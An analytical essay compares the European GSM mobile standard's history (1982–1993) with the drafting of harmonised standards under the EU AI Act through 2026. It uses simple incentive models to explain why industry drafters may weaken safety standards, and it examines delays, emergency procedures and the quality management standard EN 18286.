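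A standard could help by setting out what strict care involves, but this gives its drafters a reason to weaken it. Suppose the authority reliably enforces whatever the standard requires. A provider earns 7 under a strict standard and 9 under a weak one, so each firm that helps write the standard gains 2 by weakening it. Outsiders lose 4 for each provider, so society is worse off by 2 per provider.

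Standards committees are in principle open to anyone with a stake, but according to *Standards for Global Markets* (Buthe 2010), the participants tend to be mainly the firms that make the product, and non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented. If this holds for AI, few of the people who would lose from a weak standard will be on the committees that write it.

Abbott and Snidal draw a similar distinction in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. They treat network effects as a coordination problem and ordinary harm to others as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting even though all would be better off if nobody did. The hiring example is worse in one respect. The harm falls on applicants instead of other providers, so providers would have no reason to take care even if they could all act together.

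### Three objections to this contrast

One objection is that AI standards also help firms coordinate. Without a common standard, each large employer considering the Ghent company's hiring tool might ask for different evidence that it is fair, and so might auditors and data suppliers. If a common standard saves the company 2 in these dealings, the net cost of strict care falls from 3 to 1, and so does the expected fine needed to make it worthwhile. If the saving were above 3, strict care would be worthwhile without any fine.

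This gives companies a good reason to want a standard, but they still have a reason to want a weak one. If buyers accepted a weak text as readily as a strict one, both would bring the same saving. The provider would earn 11 under the weak text and 9 under the strict one, so it would still gain 2 from weakening the standard. Buyers can also enforce a standard only where they can see whether a product meets it. A phone that departs from its network's standard may fail to connect, which its owner will notice at once, but a hiring tool whose maker skipped the bias tests can still rank CVs smoothly in a demonstration.

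Another objection is that some firms want strict rules. A provider that already takes strict care, perhaps because its customers demand it, loses nothing from a strict text, which would raise its careless rivals' costs by 3. Even firms that are not yet careful may want a strict text if one firm's scandal drives away other firms' customers. Suppose carelessness by either of two providers costs the other 4 in lost sales. They earn 7 each if both take strict care and 6 each if neither takes any. If only one is careless, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. Each is tempted to be careless, but both would prefer an enforced strict rule to no rule. If weak care prevented a fifth of the lost sales, a weak rule would give them only 5.8 each, so they would want the strict text.

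So drafters' preferences depend on how much of the harm comes back to the companies they work for. Companies that make hiring tools may bear little of it, because rejected applicants may never learn how the software scored them. Careful firms also have a reason to favour rules that match what they already do. A large company with a legal department might support heavy documentation requirements that burden small rivals and do little for applicants.

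The GSM side of the contrast is also open to challenge, because GSM's drafters fought over money too, notably in the 1987 dispute over radio technology. Such conflicts were common in the industry. Gandal and colleagues report that Qualcomm favoured CDMA, a rival digital system, while Nokia, Siemens and Ericsson favoured GSM.

But the winner of such a fight benefits only if others adopt the system too. In the two-country example, Country 1 gets 5 from system A only when Country 2 also uses it, so Country 1 has a reason to make A good enough for Country 2 to accept. By contrast, a provider that obtains a weak safety standard gains 2 even if the standard protects nobody.

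### Committees, markets and imposed standards

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) uses a simple model to compare committees, whose members negotiate before anyone commits to a technology, with markets, where one firm commits and hopes that others will follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A hybrid in which members negotiate but may also commit on their own does better still.

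Some of the committee's delay can be useful. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up, and finds that this can favour better proposals. The harm from delay may outweigh the gain in quality, so an immediate random choice is sometimes better. Letting a neutral party break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even if that party doesn't know which proposal is best.

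Some evidence suggests that commercial conflict slows committees down. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examines the work from 1993 to 2003 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It compares standards with documents that went through the same publication process but carried no endorsement, so companies had less to fight over. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by 30 points in the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. The comparison removes routine publishing delays, but the committees that attracted more companies may also have had harder standards to write.

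Voting rules also affect how long agreement takes. Farrell and Klemperer cite a result that delays can be very long when nearly everyone must agree and nobody gains by conceding until the others do. According to Gandal and colleagues, ETSI required 71% of votes, weighted by members' turnover in Europe. This rule made it harder for a few objectors to block a standard, but it favoured European manufacturers.

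These models assume that delay hurts the people who cause it. In the two-country example, each country loses 2 or 3 for every year of deadlock. In the safety example, however, a careless provider saves 3 for every year without a standard if the authority can't enforce strict care until one exists. The AI Act reduces this incentive to delay by applying its duties even where no standard exists. But if legislators postpone the duties whenever the standards are late, careless providers again gain from delay.

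The Commission's power to adopt common specifications resembles the neutral party's power to break a deadlock, but the Commission would have a harder job. Choosing between systems A and B by coin toss would still leave both countries better off than a mismatch, whereas whoever writes a safety standard has to judge how much care is worth its cost. Farrell and Simcoe list lack of expertise among the problems with government intervention in highly technical standards, along with capture by the regulated industry and lock-in to the chosen standard.

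The market is a poor alternative here because it responds mainly to harm that buyers care about. A parent buying a cot wants it to be safe, but an employer buying a hiring tool has less reason to care about the applicants the tool rejects. A safety standard's popularity with providers and their customers is therefore weak evidence that it protects anyone else.

### The risk of choosing too early

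An agreement that enforces itself can also be hard to leave. Suppose both countries use system A when a better system, C, appears. Each country would get 7 if both adopted C, but still 2 if their systems differed. If both know these numbers, Country 1 can safely switch first, because Country 2 would then follow to get 7 instead of 2. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) reaches the same conclusion for firms with identical preferences and complete information, but finds that with incomplete information an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard.

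The example shows why information matters. If Country 1 isn't sure that Country 2 also values C at 7, it risks falling from 5 to 2 by switching first. Switching is worthwhile only if the chance that Country 2 will follow is above 60%.

Farrell and Klemperer think markets tend to give too much weight to early adopters' preferences and too little to the value of waiting. They discuss the QWERTY keyboard, whose alleged inferiority other economists dispute. In 1888 a better layout might still have appeared, whether or not one later did, but nobody stood to profit from persuading typists to wait. Farrell and Klemperer consider the case for a mandated standard strongest where technology is unlikely to improve, as with currency or the side of the road on which people drive. By that test, mandating a standard for digital mobile telephony in 1987 was risky.

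Gandal and colleagues use high-definition television to warn against setting standards too early. Japan and Europe settled on standards very early, while the United States let designs compete before choosing and, by general agreement, ended up with a better prototype. But Friesenbichler (2013), in *Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition*, notes that late adoption deprives users of network effects and can waste the money firms spent on competing systems. Friesenbichler favours setting standards early if no alternative technology exists and enough firms agree to create a critical mass. The standard should also be neutral between large and small firms, and customers should remain free to switch.

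Friesenbichler focuses on product standards and excludes standards for how a company does its work. These conditions therefore fit the AI standards only loosely, because many of those standards cover procedures such as risk management. A provider can adopt a better bias test without waiting for its rivals, so lock-in should be milder than with a radio system. But a provider that uses a newer method instead of the one in the cited standard gives up the presumption of conformity.

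A standard that specified only how to choose a test would become outdated more slowly. But insufficient care would be harder to detect, because an authority would have to judge each provider's choice of test.

### What the models leave open

These results depend on invented numbers. If strict care cost 6 and still spared outsiders only 5 in harm, the weak text would be better for society. Theory can't establish the true costs and harms, how much of the harm providers end up bearing, or the chance of detection. There is also no enforcement record from which to estimate the chance of detection, because the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet.

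Even for compatibility standards, Farrell and Simcoe find little systematic evidence on whether committees, markets or imposed standards work best. The length of a delay alone does not show why a committee is slow. Its members may be improving the standard, fighting over whose technology wins or putting off a costly duty, or the subject may be hard.

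## The historical record of GSM, 1982 to 1993

In the early 1980s most mobile phones were car phones, and few of them worked outside their own country. The Nordic countries shared an analogue system called NMT from 1981. Britain adapted an American design, and France, Germany and Italy developed national systems. Each market was small, so phones and network equipment were expensive. Even at the end of 1993 the analogue systems had only 7.4 million users among Western Europe's 300 million people, according to *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013). Three engineers and officials who worked on GSM or its successors wrote this history.

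Unlike today, most telephone operators at the time were state-owned national monopolies that also acted as regulators and protected their country's equipment makers, according to a 2007 talk by Philippe Dupuis, who led the French delegation in the GSM group (Dupuis (2007), *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation*).

In 1979 a world radio conference made frequencies around 900 MHz available for mobile phones. In June 1982 the Dutch administration warned CEPT that countries would soon fill this unused band with incompatible systems, and that Europe would then lose its last chance of a common system in the 20th century. The Nordic administrations agreed. CEPT set aside two blocks of 25 MHz and created the Groupe Spécial Mobile, which first met that December.

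Few people had much reason to expect GSM to succeed. *The Road To GSM* (Haug, 2007) describes CEPT as a slow organisation of 26 countries that rarely reached unanimity and whose members often failed to follow its voluntary standards. Haug, who chaired the GSM group for its first nine years, remembers doubts about the project both inside and outside the telephone administrations.

The administrations had settled a few principles before the group began. According to *Shaping Technology as a Means of Transforming Society* (Bender, 1999), a sociologist's case study, the system had to allow competing operators in the same country, and the standard was to describe what each part of the network did but leave its construction to the manufacturer. Nobody had yet decided that the system would be digital. In 1984 the group agreed on a telephone system that would also give access to the digital services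 then planned for fixed lines, which meant sending speech digitally by radio. Nobody yet knew exactly how to do that well enough for a commercial product.

### France and Germany drop their own system

In 1983 French and German manufacturers proposed a new analogue standard for their two countries, partly to keep out the Nordic and British systems. France and Germany abandoned this plan in autumn 1984 and committed to whatever system the GSM group produced. They also announced trials of the riskiest parts, digital radio transmission and the compression of speech into a small number of bits. Other countries then started experimental programmes, and Italy and the United Kingdom joined the Franco-German cooperation over the next two years.

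The manufacturers' resistance to foreign analogue systems had the unplanned benefit of leaving the mobile market in France and Germany "untapped", in Dupuis's word, and much of the 900 MHz band empty. Two of Europe's largest countries therefore had many potential customers for GSM and few analogue customers to move to it. But Britain and the Nordic countries had opened analogue networks at 900 MHz, so GSM had to be at least as good as those in most respects and better in some.

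### The Paris trials and the Madeira meeting

In late summer 1986 the administrations invited manufacturers to submit experimental radio systems, and the group chose eight for testing. These were provisional assemblies of components, not complete phone networks. CNET, the French telephone administration's research centre, tested them in Paris in December 1986 and January 1987. The group wanted to know how efficiently each system used the radio spectrum, how good speech sounded, whether hand-held phones and data transmission would be practical, and what phones and networks would cost.

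The main dispute was over the width of the radio channel. Time-division multiple access (TDMA) lets several phones share one channel by giving each a short time slot in a rapidly repeating cycle. The narrowband version chosen for GSM fits eight calls into a 200 kHz channel, whereas CD900, the wideband system backed by the French manufacturer Alcatel, fitted sixty into a 6 MHz channel.

CD900 was the most developed of the digital designs. The German company SEL had worked on it since the early 1980s, and Alcatel acquired both SEL and the design in December 1986, just as the Paris tests were starting. But the group's radio and speech experts unanimously preferred narrowband. Bender reports that they objected mainly because CD900 had more capacity than operators needed, which would make networks unnecessarily expensive. They also feared that an unfamiliar technology would need more research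 and delay the launch. Alcatel replied that the assessment wasn't objective.

The choice also affected which companies would profit. Adopting CD900 whole would have made Alcatel the main contractor for Europe's mobile networks, and no government could have persuaded Ericsson or Siemens to work as its subcontractor. Narrowband combined ideas from several consortia, so all the large European manufacturers could take part. Bender regards this compromise as industrial policy carried out through a technical specification, and thinks it made the standard more complex.

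The GSM group met in Funchal, Madeira, in February 1987. It agreed that the system would be digital, use TDMA and compress speech to 13,000 bits per second. Every delegation except the French and German ones supported narrowband, a split Haug records as 13 to 2. Under CEPT's unanimity rule, two delegations were enough to block a decision.

Haug says that within both countries, working-level staff preferred narrowband and senior officials preferred wideband. The British representative, Stephen Temple, suggested that the meeting adopt a "working assumption" and leave the formal choice for later. In *Diplomacy required*, part of the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson's own company history, Haug explains that this let the French and German representatives "save their own skins", because the group was continuing with narrowband only "temporarily".

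### From Madeira to Bonn

According to Dupuis, the French and German administrations spent March and April trying to join the majority. They met Alcatel on 18 March, their directors general met a week later, and officials of the four cooperating countries met in Bonn on 22 and 23 April. Meanwhile, the group's radio experts kept refining the narrowband design.

Ericsson's *All agreed* gives more attention to a seminar in Brussels on 7 and 8 April. Philippe Glotin, the head of Alcatel's mobile division, heard speaker after speaker argue for narrowband there and realised that the others would go ahead with or without Alcatel. If this is right, the engineers' near-unanimity put pressure on Alcatel well before any minister signed anything. France and Germany preferred a different system from the one their neighbours were settling on, and holding out made sense only if their system still had a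 chance of being chosen.

On 19 May 1987 representatives of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Bonn. According to the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*, they agreed that Europe should have one mobile standard and that network operators in the four countries must cooperate to offer commercial service by 1991. They also confirmed the choice of narrowband TDMA and called for a wider agreement among operators, which the British had asked for.

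The French got something in return, although the participants disagree about its value. Östen Mäkitalo, a Swedish engineer, dismisses the French changes to error correction and modulation as "one or two trivial improvements", accepted for the sake of appearances. Dupuis stresses a different French contribution, slow frequency hopping. The phone keeps changing frequency during a call, so it loses only a little of the signal if one frequency is weak where it is standing. The Madeira meeting had already required every phone to support hopping and let operators decide whether to use it. At France's request, the Bonn signatories insisted on the feature so that nobody could remove it later. Dupuis thinks that without it a rival technology, CDMA, would soon have overtaken GSM.

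### The operators' memorandum

The Council adopted its directive reserving part of the 900 MHz band on 25 June, five weeks after Bonn. That month the GSM group also began writing the detailed specifications. But manufacturers still had no customers for the new system, and a company that spent heavily on digital equipment took the risk that operators would stay with analogue.

To deal with this problem, Temple drafted the GSM memorandum of understanding with Haug and officials from the other three countries. In Ericsson's history, Temple summarises it as two promises by each operator, that its next generation of networks would follow the common standard and that they would enter service in 1991. Temple says that the first promise created a market around which manufacturers could plan their investments, and that the second "gave it momentum".

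The date mattered because nobody buys a digital phone before there is a network for it, and an operator earns nothing from a network before there are phones. Because the date was shared, manufacturers would receive large orders at about the same time, which lowered the cost of each unit. The operators also agreed to coordinate procurement, numbering and the principles for charging one another when customers travelled.

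The GSM Memorandum of Understanding was signed in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. Selian, *3G Mobile Licensing Policy*, a case study for the International Telecommunication Union, lists 15 signatories. Twelve countries had one each, and the United Kingdom had three: the operators Cellnet and Racal-Vodafone, and the Department of Trade and Industry. The Department was a government ministry, which probably explains why Temple's presentation *GSM MOU* (2007) counts 14 operators.

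Orders followed within about a year. The group identified the specifications that manufacturers needed in order to bid and finished them well enough for operators to invite tenders in 1988. Operators signed ten infrastructure contracts that autumn, which Hillebrand and colleagues call "the point of no return". Both operators and manufacturers now had money at stake, so abandoning the standard would have been expensive regardless of the memorandum's terms.

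### Writing the specifications

The 1987 agreements had fixed basic parameters such as the 200 kHz channel width, but manufacturers needed more detail to build equipment such as telephone exchanges. The standard divided the network into parts, such as phones, base stations and switching centres, and specified the signals that passed between them. An operator could then buy its base stations from one company and its switches from another. Each company could design the inside of its equipment as it liked, provided the equipment behaved as specified at the interface.

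Dupuis says that the engineers wrote 6,000 pages in three years to make the first networks possible. Hillebrand and colleagues give about 3,000 pages for the 1988 tender documents and about 5,000 for the set published in 1990. The work also needed many more people. Germany's project group grew from 39 experts at its start in 1987 to over 600 by 1992, although it was also preparing the German network.

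Until the summer of 1987, manufacturers had no seats in the group, and national delegations presented their research for them. The group then let manufacturers attend as part of those delegations. When the work moved to ETSI in March 1989, they could take part as members in their own right. Selian credits ETSI's more equal structure with speeding up the specifications. The effect may have been smaller, because more than half of the 1990 specifications, by page count, already existed in some form before the transfer. Hillebrand and colleagues say that the group's working methods hardly changed.

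The engineers couldn't specify every planned feature in time for 1991, so they met their deadline by choosing a smaller set, called phase 1, which they froze in January 1990. After that they could correct errors and fill gaps but not add features. Phase 1 covered telephone calls, roaming between countries, call forwarding, call barring and the security system based on SIM cards. Text messaging, which the group had included in its plans in the mid-1980s, had a lower priority and moved to phase 2.

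### Networks without phones

GSM's official launch date was 1 July 1991, but it isn't clear who chose it. Karlsson and Lugn's *Run-up to the GSM premiere* says that the European Community set the date, not the GSM group. A German history from 1994, quoted in WirelessMoves' *Some background info on the First GSM Call on July 1st 1991* (2011), says that the postal ministers agreed on it in the mid-1980s. Both accounts place the decision outside the GSM group.

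Only two operators were ready on the day. In Helsinki, the former Finnish prime minister Harri Holkeri made the first official GSM call to the city manager of Tampere, over the network of Radiolinja, a new company. His call to Turku failed. Radiolinja had ordered its network from Nokia in 1989, before Nokia had a finished system or Radiolinja had a licence.

By then other networks were also technically able to carry calls, and the engineers had finished the standard a year and a half earlier, but no phone had yet passed the tests for type approval. *GSM Goes to Market* (Sinclair, 2007) gives several reasons. The requirements were complex, and each country had its own approval rules. Nobody could check whether a phone complied with the standard, because the system simulator, which imitates a network so that a laboratory can test a phone, did not exist yet.

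The operators solved the problem largely by themselves. Members of the memorandum group paid for the simulator and later set up a company to share its cost. They also introduced a simplified test called interim type approval, which the first phone passed on 26 May 1992, almost eleven months after the official launch. The Ghent company would not face quite the same obstacle with its hiring tool, since the tool's maker may assess it without an outside laboratory, but the company would still need a workable test for whatever the standard required.

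Mannesmann, a new German operator, suffered most from the shortage because it had no analogue network to earn money from while it waited. Its head, George Schmitt, said that GSM stood for "God Send Mobiles". According to Ericsson's *God send mobiles*, only two models worked at the German launch, and after about a minute of conversation the speech began to sound like crumpling metal. Schmitt ordered 30,000 phones from Ericsson for delivery before the end of 1992 and constantly pressed its factories to deliver. The first deliveries were three weeks late, but Schmitt did not claim the penalty.

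Many of the earliest GSM phones were for cars or came with a handle. According to Mobile Phone Museum's *Motorola International 3200*, that phone was the first hand-portable GSM model and was approved on 3 September 1992. Nokia launched its own hand-portable GSM phone two months later. In June 1992, Finland's state operator and Vodafone signed the first international roaming agreement, and that autumn networks opened in France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and the Nordic countries.

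By the end of 1993 there were 32 GSM networks in 18 countries or territories, including one network in Australia. They had about a million users, an impressive number after little more than a year of general service but only about a seventh of the number on Western Europe's analogue systems. GSM was not yet proof that a European standard would succeed worldwide, and the people running it did not foresee that success. Hillebrand (2007), in *Evolution and Globalisation of the GSM/UMTS Standards from 1994 to 2000*, compares a forecast made for the Commission in 1990 with Western Europe's eventual 245 million users and says that everybody was surprised.

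### Correcting and extending the standard

Work on phase 2 began in 1991, before most networks had opened. The engineers corrected errors in phase 1, some of which operators had found only by running real networks. They also added services, including fax and data, call waiting and caller number display. Phase 1 phones had to keep working on phase 2 networks, and phase 2 phones had to get at least the basic services on phase 1 networks. Without this rule, early customers would have paid for phones that soon became useless, and operators would have had a reason to delay upgrading.

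Most participants assumed that phase 2, which they froze in October 1995, would complete the system. But in March 1993 Nokia submitted a one-page paper arguing that GSM would need better speech quality and more capacity to stay competitive until the third generation arrived. After some controversy and a workshop in Helsinki in October 1993, the committee agreed to keep extending GSM for as long as there was demand, which it later did in yearly releases.

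The history of GSM only partly supports the worry that choosing a standard early locks in its faults. The radio system chosen in 1987 stayed in place, but speech coding, data services and much else improved, because the engineers had left room for additions and a committee remained in charge of the text after publication.

### Did the Commission make the difference?

Dupuis judges that the Commission "did not help much". Dupuis accepts that Commission officials supported a single European standard. But their experts had a different vision of it, doubted that the GSM group could reach consensus and questioned whether digital technology was feasible.

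Academic writers tend to be more generous. Pelkmans (2001), in *The GSM standard*, attributes GSM's success mainly to governance, the coordination of many public and private actors at several levels. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, goes further and credits the Commission with "pivotal supranational leadership". Selian quotes the phrase and argues that the Commission succeeded by linking GSM to the single European market.

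Pelkmans and Dupuis can both be right, because the administrations, ministers, operators and manufacturers plainly coordinated with one another and could have done so without the Commission in the lead. Bach's claim conflicts more directly with Dupuis's. Selian's study adds little independent support for Bach's claim, because the key sentence in it is Bach's. Selian's chronology is also doubtful here. The study presents the 1987 directive as a result of the Commission's Green Paper on telecommunications, but the Green Paper came out in June 1987, the same month the Council adopted the directive.

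Dupuis was not a neutral observer either. In 1986 the Commission offered to pay for the GSM group's secretariat if it moved to Brussels. The national administrations saw the offer as a Trojan horse that threatened their control over telecommunications, so they refused it, and the office opened in Paris. As a senior French delegate, Dupuis may well have remembered the Commission's part unkindly twenty years later.

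Bender thinks that the Commission greatly affected GSM's direction and speed from the mid-1980s, but also that GSM strengthened the Commission. In 1983 the Commission was a weak participant in telecommunications, though its programme was ambitious. Four years later it could demand regulatory powers, partly because the GSM project had made purely national regulation look outdated. If Bender is right, the Commission's power in the 1990s was partly a result of GSM, and a historian who starts from that decade could easily mistake it for a cause.

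The best argument for a substantial European contribution concerns spectrum. CEPT had set aside the 900 MHz band in 1982, but Haug says that members often ignored CEPT's decisions. The directive legally required governments to clear part of the band by 1 January 1991, and the operators knew this when they promised in September 1987 to open networks in 1991. Selian reports that the Commission had also raised the issue with heads of government in December 1986, so it may have added to the pressure for one system before the Madeira meeting. None of this shows that the Commission influenced the choice between narrowband and wideband.

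### What the participants' accounts are worth

Much of the detailed evidence comes from participants. Haug, Dupuis, Temple, Sinclair and Hillebrand all gave presentations at the same anniversary meeting in Cyprus in March 2007. Their accounts are valuable because they include details that official texts leave out, such as the split between senior and junior officials in France and Germany, or the use of the term "working assumption" to save face.

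These accounts are less reliable on who deserves the credit. Temple drafted the memorandum and calls it "pivotal". Dupuis led the French delegation and thinks that a feature France insisted on saved GSM from failing early. In Ericsson's history, an Ericsson engineer says the Nordic design won because of practical experience. Any of them may be right, but each knew one part of the work better than the rest. The record also favours success, because people from a failed committee would not have held an anniversary conference.

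Accounts also differ on plain facts. According to Ericsson's history, ministers or representatives of 15 countries signed the Bonn declaration, but the surviving British copy has four signatories. Haug remembers that the Madeira meeting adopted narrowband as its working assumption, while Dupuis remembers two working assumptions, one for each system. Cambridge Wireless' *Revealing hidden history UK's mobile industry*, a report on a later talk by Temple, places the meeting in Madrid. A contemporary document should usually settle such disagreements. Where there is none, participants are most believable on points that don't flatter their own side, as when Dupuis says that French and German manufacturers resisted foreign standards because they hadn't invented them.

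Manninen (2002) tried to avoid these problems in *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards*, a historian's thesis based on archives. Manninen criticises earlier studies for looking at GSM from a single country or putting theory before facts. The thesis attributes GSM's success to how the committee worked, including its flexibility and its independence in a crisis, and above all to a Nordic view that technology should serve society's needs. Manninen wrote in Finland with help from Haug and other Nordic engineers, so this conclusion may also partly reflect where the sources were.

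### Engineers, ministers, spectrum and orders

The engineers did the most work, and the Paris tests gave them a result that persuaded almost everyone. If the engineers had been evenly divided in February 1987, ministers would have had no obvious winner to endorse. But the engineers could not overrule France and Germany, and a standard without those two countries would have lost much of its market. The ministers ended this deadlock at Bonn. This was a smaller achievement than it sounds, since senior officials in two of the four governments had helped to create the deadlock, and Alcatel was already giving way.

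GSM needed spectrum, but that doesn't explain why operators built networks. Their commitment to do so has the clearest link to what happened next. They made it in September 1987, held tenders the following spring and summer, and had signed ten contracts by the autumn. Hillebrand and colleagues likewise name two main causes of GSM's success, the standardisation work and the operators' voluntary commitment. Most signatories missed the launch date, but the commitment gave manufacturers enough confidence to keep investing until the phones arrived.

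GSM's later commercial success also had causes outside the GSM group's control. European governments were licensing competing operators just as the standard became usable, and newcomers such as Mannesmann pushed harder for phones than a monopoly with a profitable analogue network might have done. Temple considers competition indispensable to that success, and Selian describes the timing as fortunate.

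These categories also overlap more than the debate about credit suggests. In most of the countries involved, the same state-owned administration sent engineers to the committee, helped manage the radio spectrum, advised the minister and would later buy the network. The main exception was the United Kingdom, which had two licensed operators. Elsewhere, a government could commit to buying a GSM network through the operator it owned, without having to order any private company to adopt the standard.

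## The record of the AI Act standards, 2021 to December 2026

The operators who promised to buy GSM networks also sent engineers to write the standard. JTC 21 had no customers waiting for its standards when it began work in June 2021. Its timetable depended on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed that April and legislators kept changing for another three years.

### Two missed deadlines

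In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. Both JTC 21's secretariat and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, give that deadline. The main high-risk rules in the final Act, published in July 2024, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Standards delivered on time would have given companies about fifteen months to study them and adapt their products.

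By September 2025 this margin had gone. That month the secretariat briefed national officials in Brussels. Its slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so the earliest would appear at about the time companies had to comply.

The slides also give August 2026 as the deadline in the Commission's revised request, but the request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, three weeks before the briefing. Perhaps the secretariat was working towards the date when the high-risk rules were due to apply.

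The secretariat attributed the slow progress to the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed mainly a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Both explanations can be true, because a committee can have many members but few who understand both machine learning and the writing of standards.

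The Commission contributed to the delay too. JTC 21 had to start from a request based on a draft law, and the request based on the final Act came two months after the original deadline. Some companies may also have preferred a slow committee, but neither the secretariat nor the Commission had much reason to raise that in public.

The standards also have to fit together, although different working groups write them. ETUC reports that a task group expected inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the drafts, and had begun testing examples to see which draft should cover each point.

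### From working draft to citation

A requested standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A working group of JTC 21 writes a draft and works through its members' comments.
2. The Commission checks whether the draft is likely to qualify for citation. In Copenhagen its officials confirmed that they would do this for every requested standard before public enquiry.
3. National standards bodies hold a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country may comment, including people who don't belong to the national body.
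4. The working group decides how to respond to the comments.
5. National members hold a formal vote on the final text.
6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
7. The European Commission reviews the published text and, if it is satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal.

The timing of the Commission's checks matters because the text becomes harder to change with each step. CEN-CENELEC (2021), in answers about electromagnetic compatibility standards, explained that once the formal vote has started, nobody can change the text except for the annexes that link it to the law. If the Commission found a serious fault only after publication, the committee would have to prepare an amended version while companies waited.

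An early check reduces this risk and gives the Commission more influence over the content than its formal power to accept or refuse a finished standard suggests. In late 2025, for example, Commission officials reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements it needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The drafters wrote the new clauses themselves, but they had a strong reason to satisfy the Commission.

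### The emergency measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, stopped registering new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This applied only to new proposals, and JTC 21 still finished EN 18274, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the ten the Commission had requested.

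Two weeks later CEN and CENELEC went further. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an "exceptional package of measures" that their technical boards adopted between 14 and 16 October. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The drafts would then go to the working groups for information and final comments before the public enquiry. The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry had a positive outcome. They wanted the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

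If an enquiry is positive and the vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, which it will start preparing straight after publication. The standard on bias could therefore be published with a serious gap that someone had pointed out in the draft. If the Commission cited that version, companies could rely on it until a better one replaced it.

The GSM engineers also corrected their standard after publication, but they had help from operators, who found errors by running networks and had good commercial reasons to get them fixed. Correcting a weak test for bias would depend more on outsiders noticing the weakness and persuading the committee to act.

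Several members of the technical committee objected to the measures. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, summarises their warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The small group was drafting the accelerated texts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which CMS says members were finding it particularly hard to agree.

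CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary. It said it had consulted its institutional partners and the "Annex III organisations", which represent groups such as consumers, workers and small firms. It also said that each draft would still go to its working group and that the public enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

This reply addresses access better than influence. Everyone may still comment, but a comment carries less weight if the drafters can publish before acting on it. But the normal procedure had already missed two deadlines, and the critics' preferred process would presumably have taken longer. The Commission's early check also offers some protection against the faults its officials recognise.

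Concern about openness has continued. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the standards bodies' work.

### EN 18286, the first finished standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first requested standard to reach public enquiry. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, and closed on 22 January 2026. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft. The first finished standard therefore seems to have gone through a formal vote, even though the emergency measures allowed committees to skip it.

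CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. EN 18286 was the first standard to give companies a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, more than three years after the Commission's first request.

A quality management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to try to ensure that its products meet requirements. In the version of EN 18286 that CEN-CENELEC put out for enquiry, "quality" means compliance with regulatory requirements, particularly those of the AI Act. ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. An employer might be pleased with a hiring tool that saves two days of work per vacancy, but the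 tool would lack quality as the EN 18286 draft defines it if it discriminated unlawfully.

The enquiry draft requires a provider to identify the rules that apply to its systems, decide which systems its quality management covers and write a compliance strategy. Other clauses deal with staff competence, data management, testing, suppliers and changes to the product. The provider must also monitor its systems after they go on the market and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, which include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

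For each essential requirement, the provider can show compliance through a cited harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard, its own technical solution or a combination of these. EN 18286 therefore organises the work of compliance, but much of the technical content has to come from elsewhere.

EN 18286 can therefore help the software company in Ghent decide who is responsible for bias testing, how to record the results and what to do when recruiters report a problem. The standard doesn't set an acceptable difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates. No harmonised standard on bias exists yet, so the company would have to look elsewhere, for example to ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 international specification on treating unwanted bias in certain machine learning tasks. It would then have to justify its choice without a presumption of conformity on bias.

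The enquiry draft is more specific about people's rights than an ordinary quality manual. A note suggests ways to check how well a provider has dealt with risks to fundamental rights, including consulting affected people, testing in real conditions and review by independent experts. A provider could follow the standard without using all of these methods, and the annex on consultation is informative, meaning it is guidance.

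A company with an existing quality system can add the requirements of EN 18286 to it instead of setting up a separate one. A medical device maker, for example, can add them to the system it runs under ISO 13485, the quality standard for its industry. Small companies may also need less of the standard than its publicity implies, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus extended a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms.

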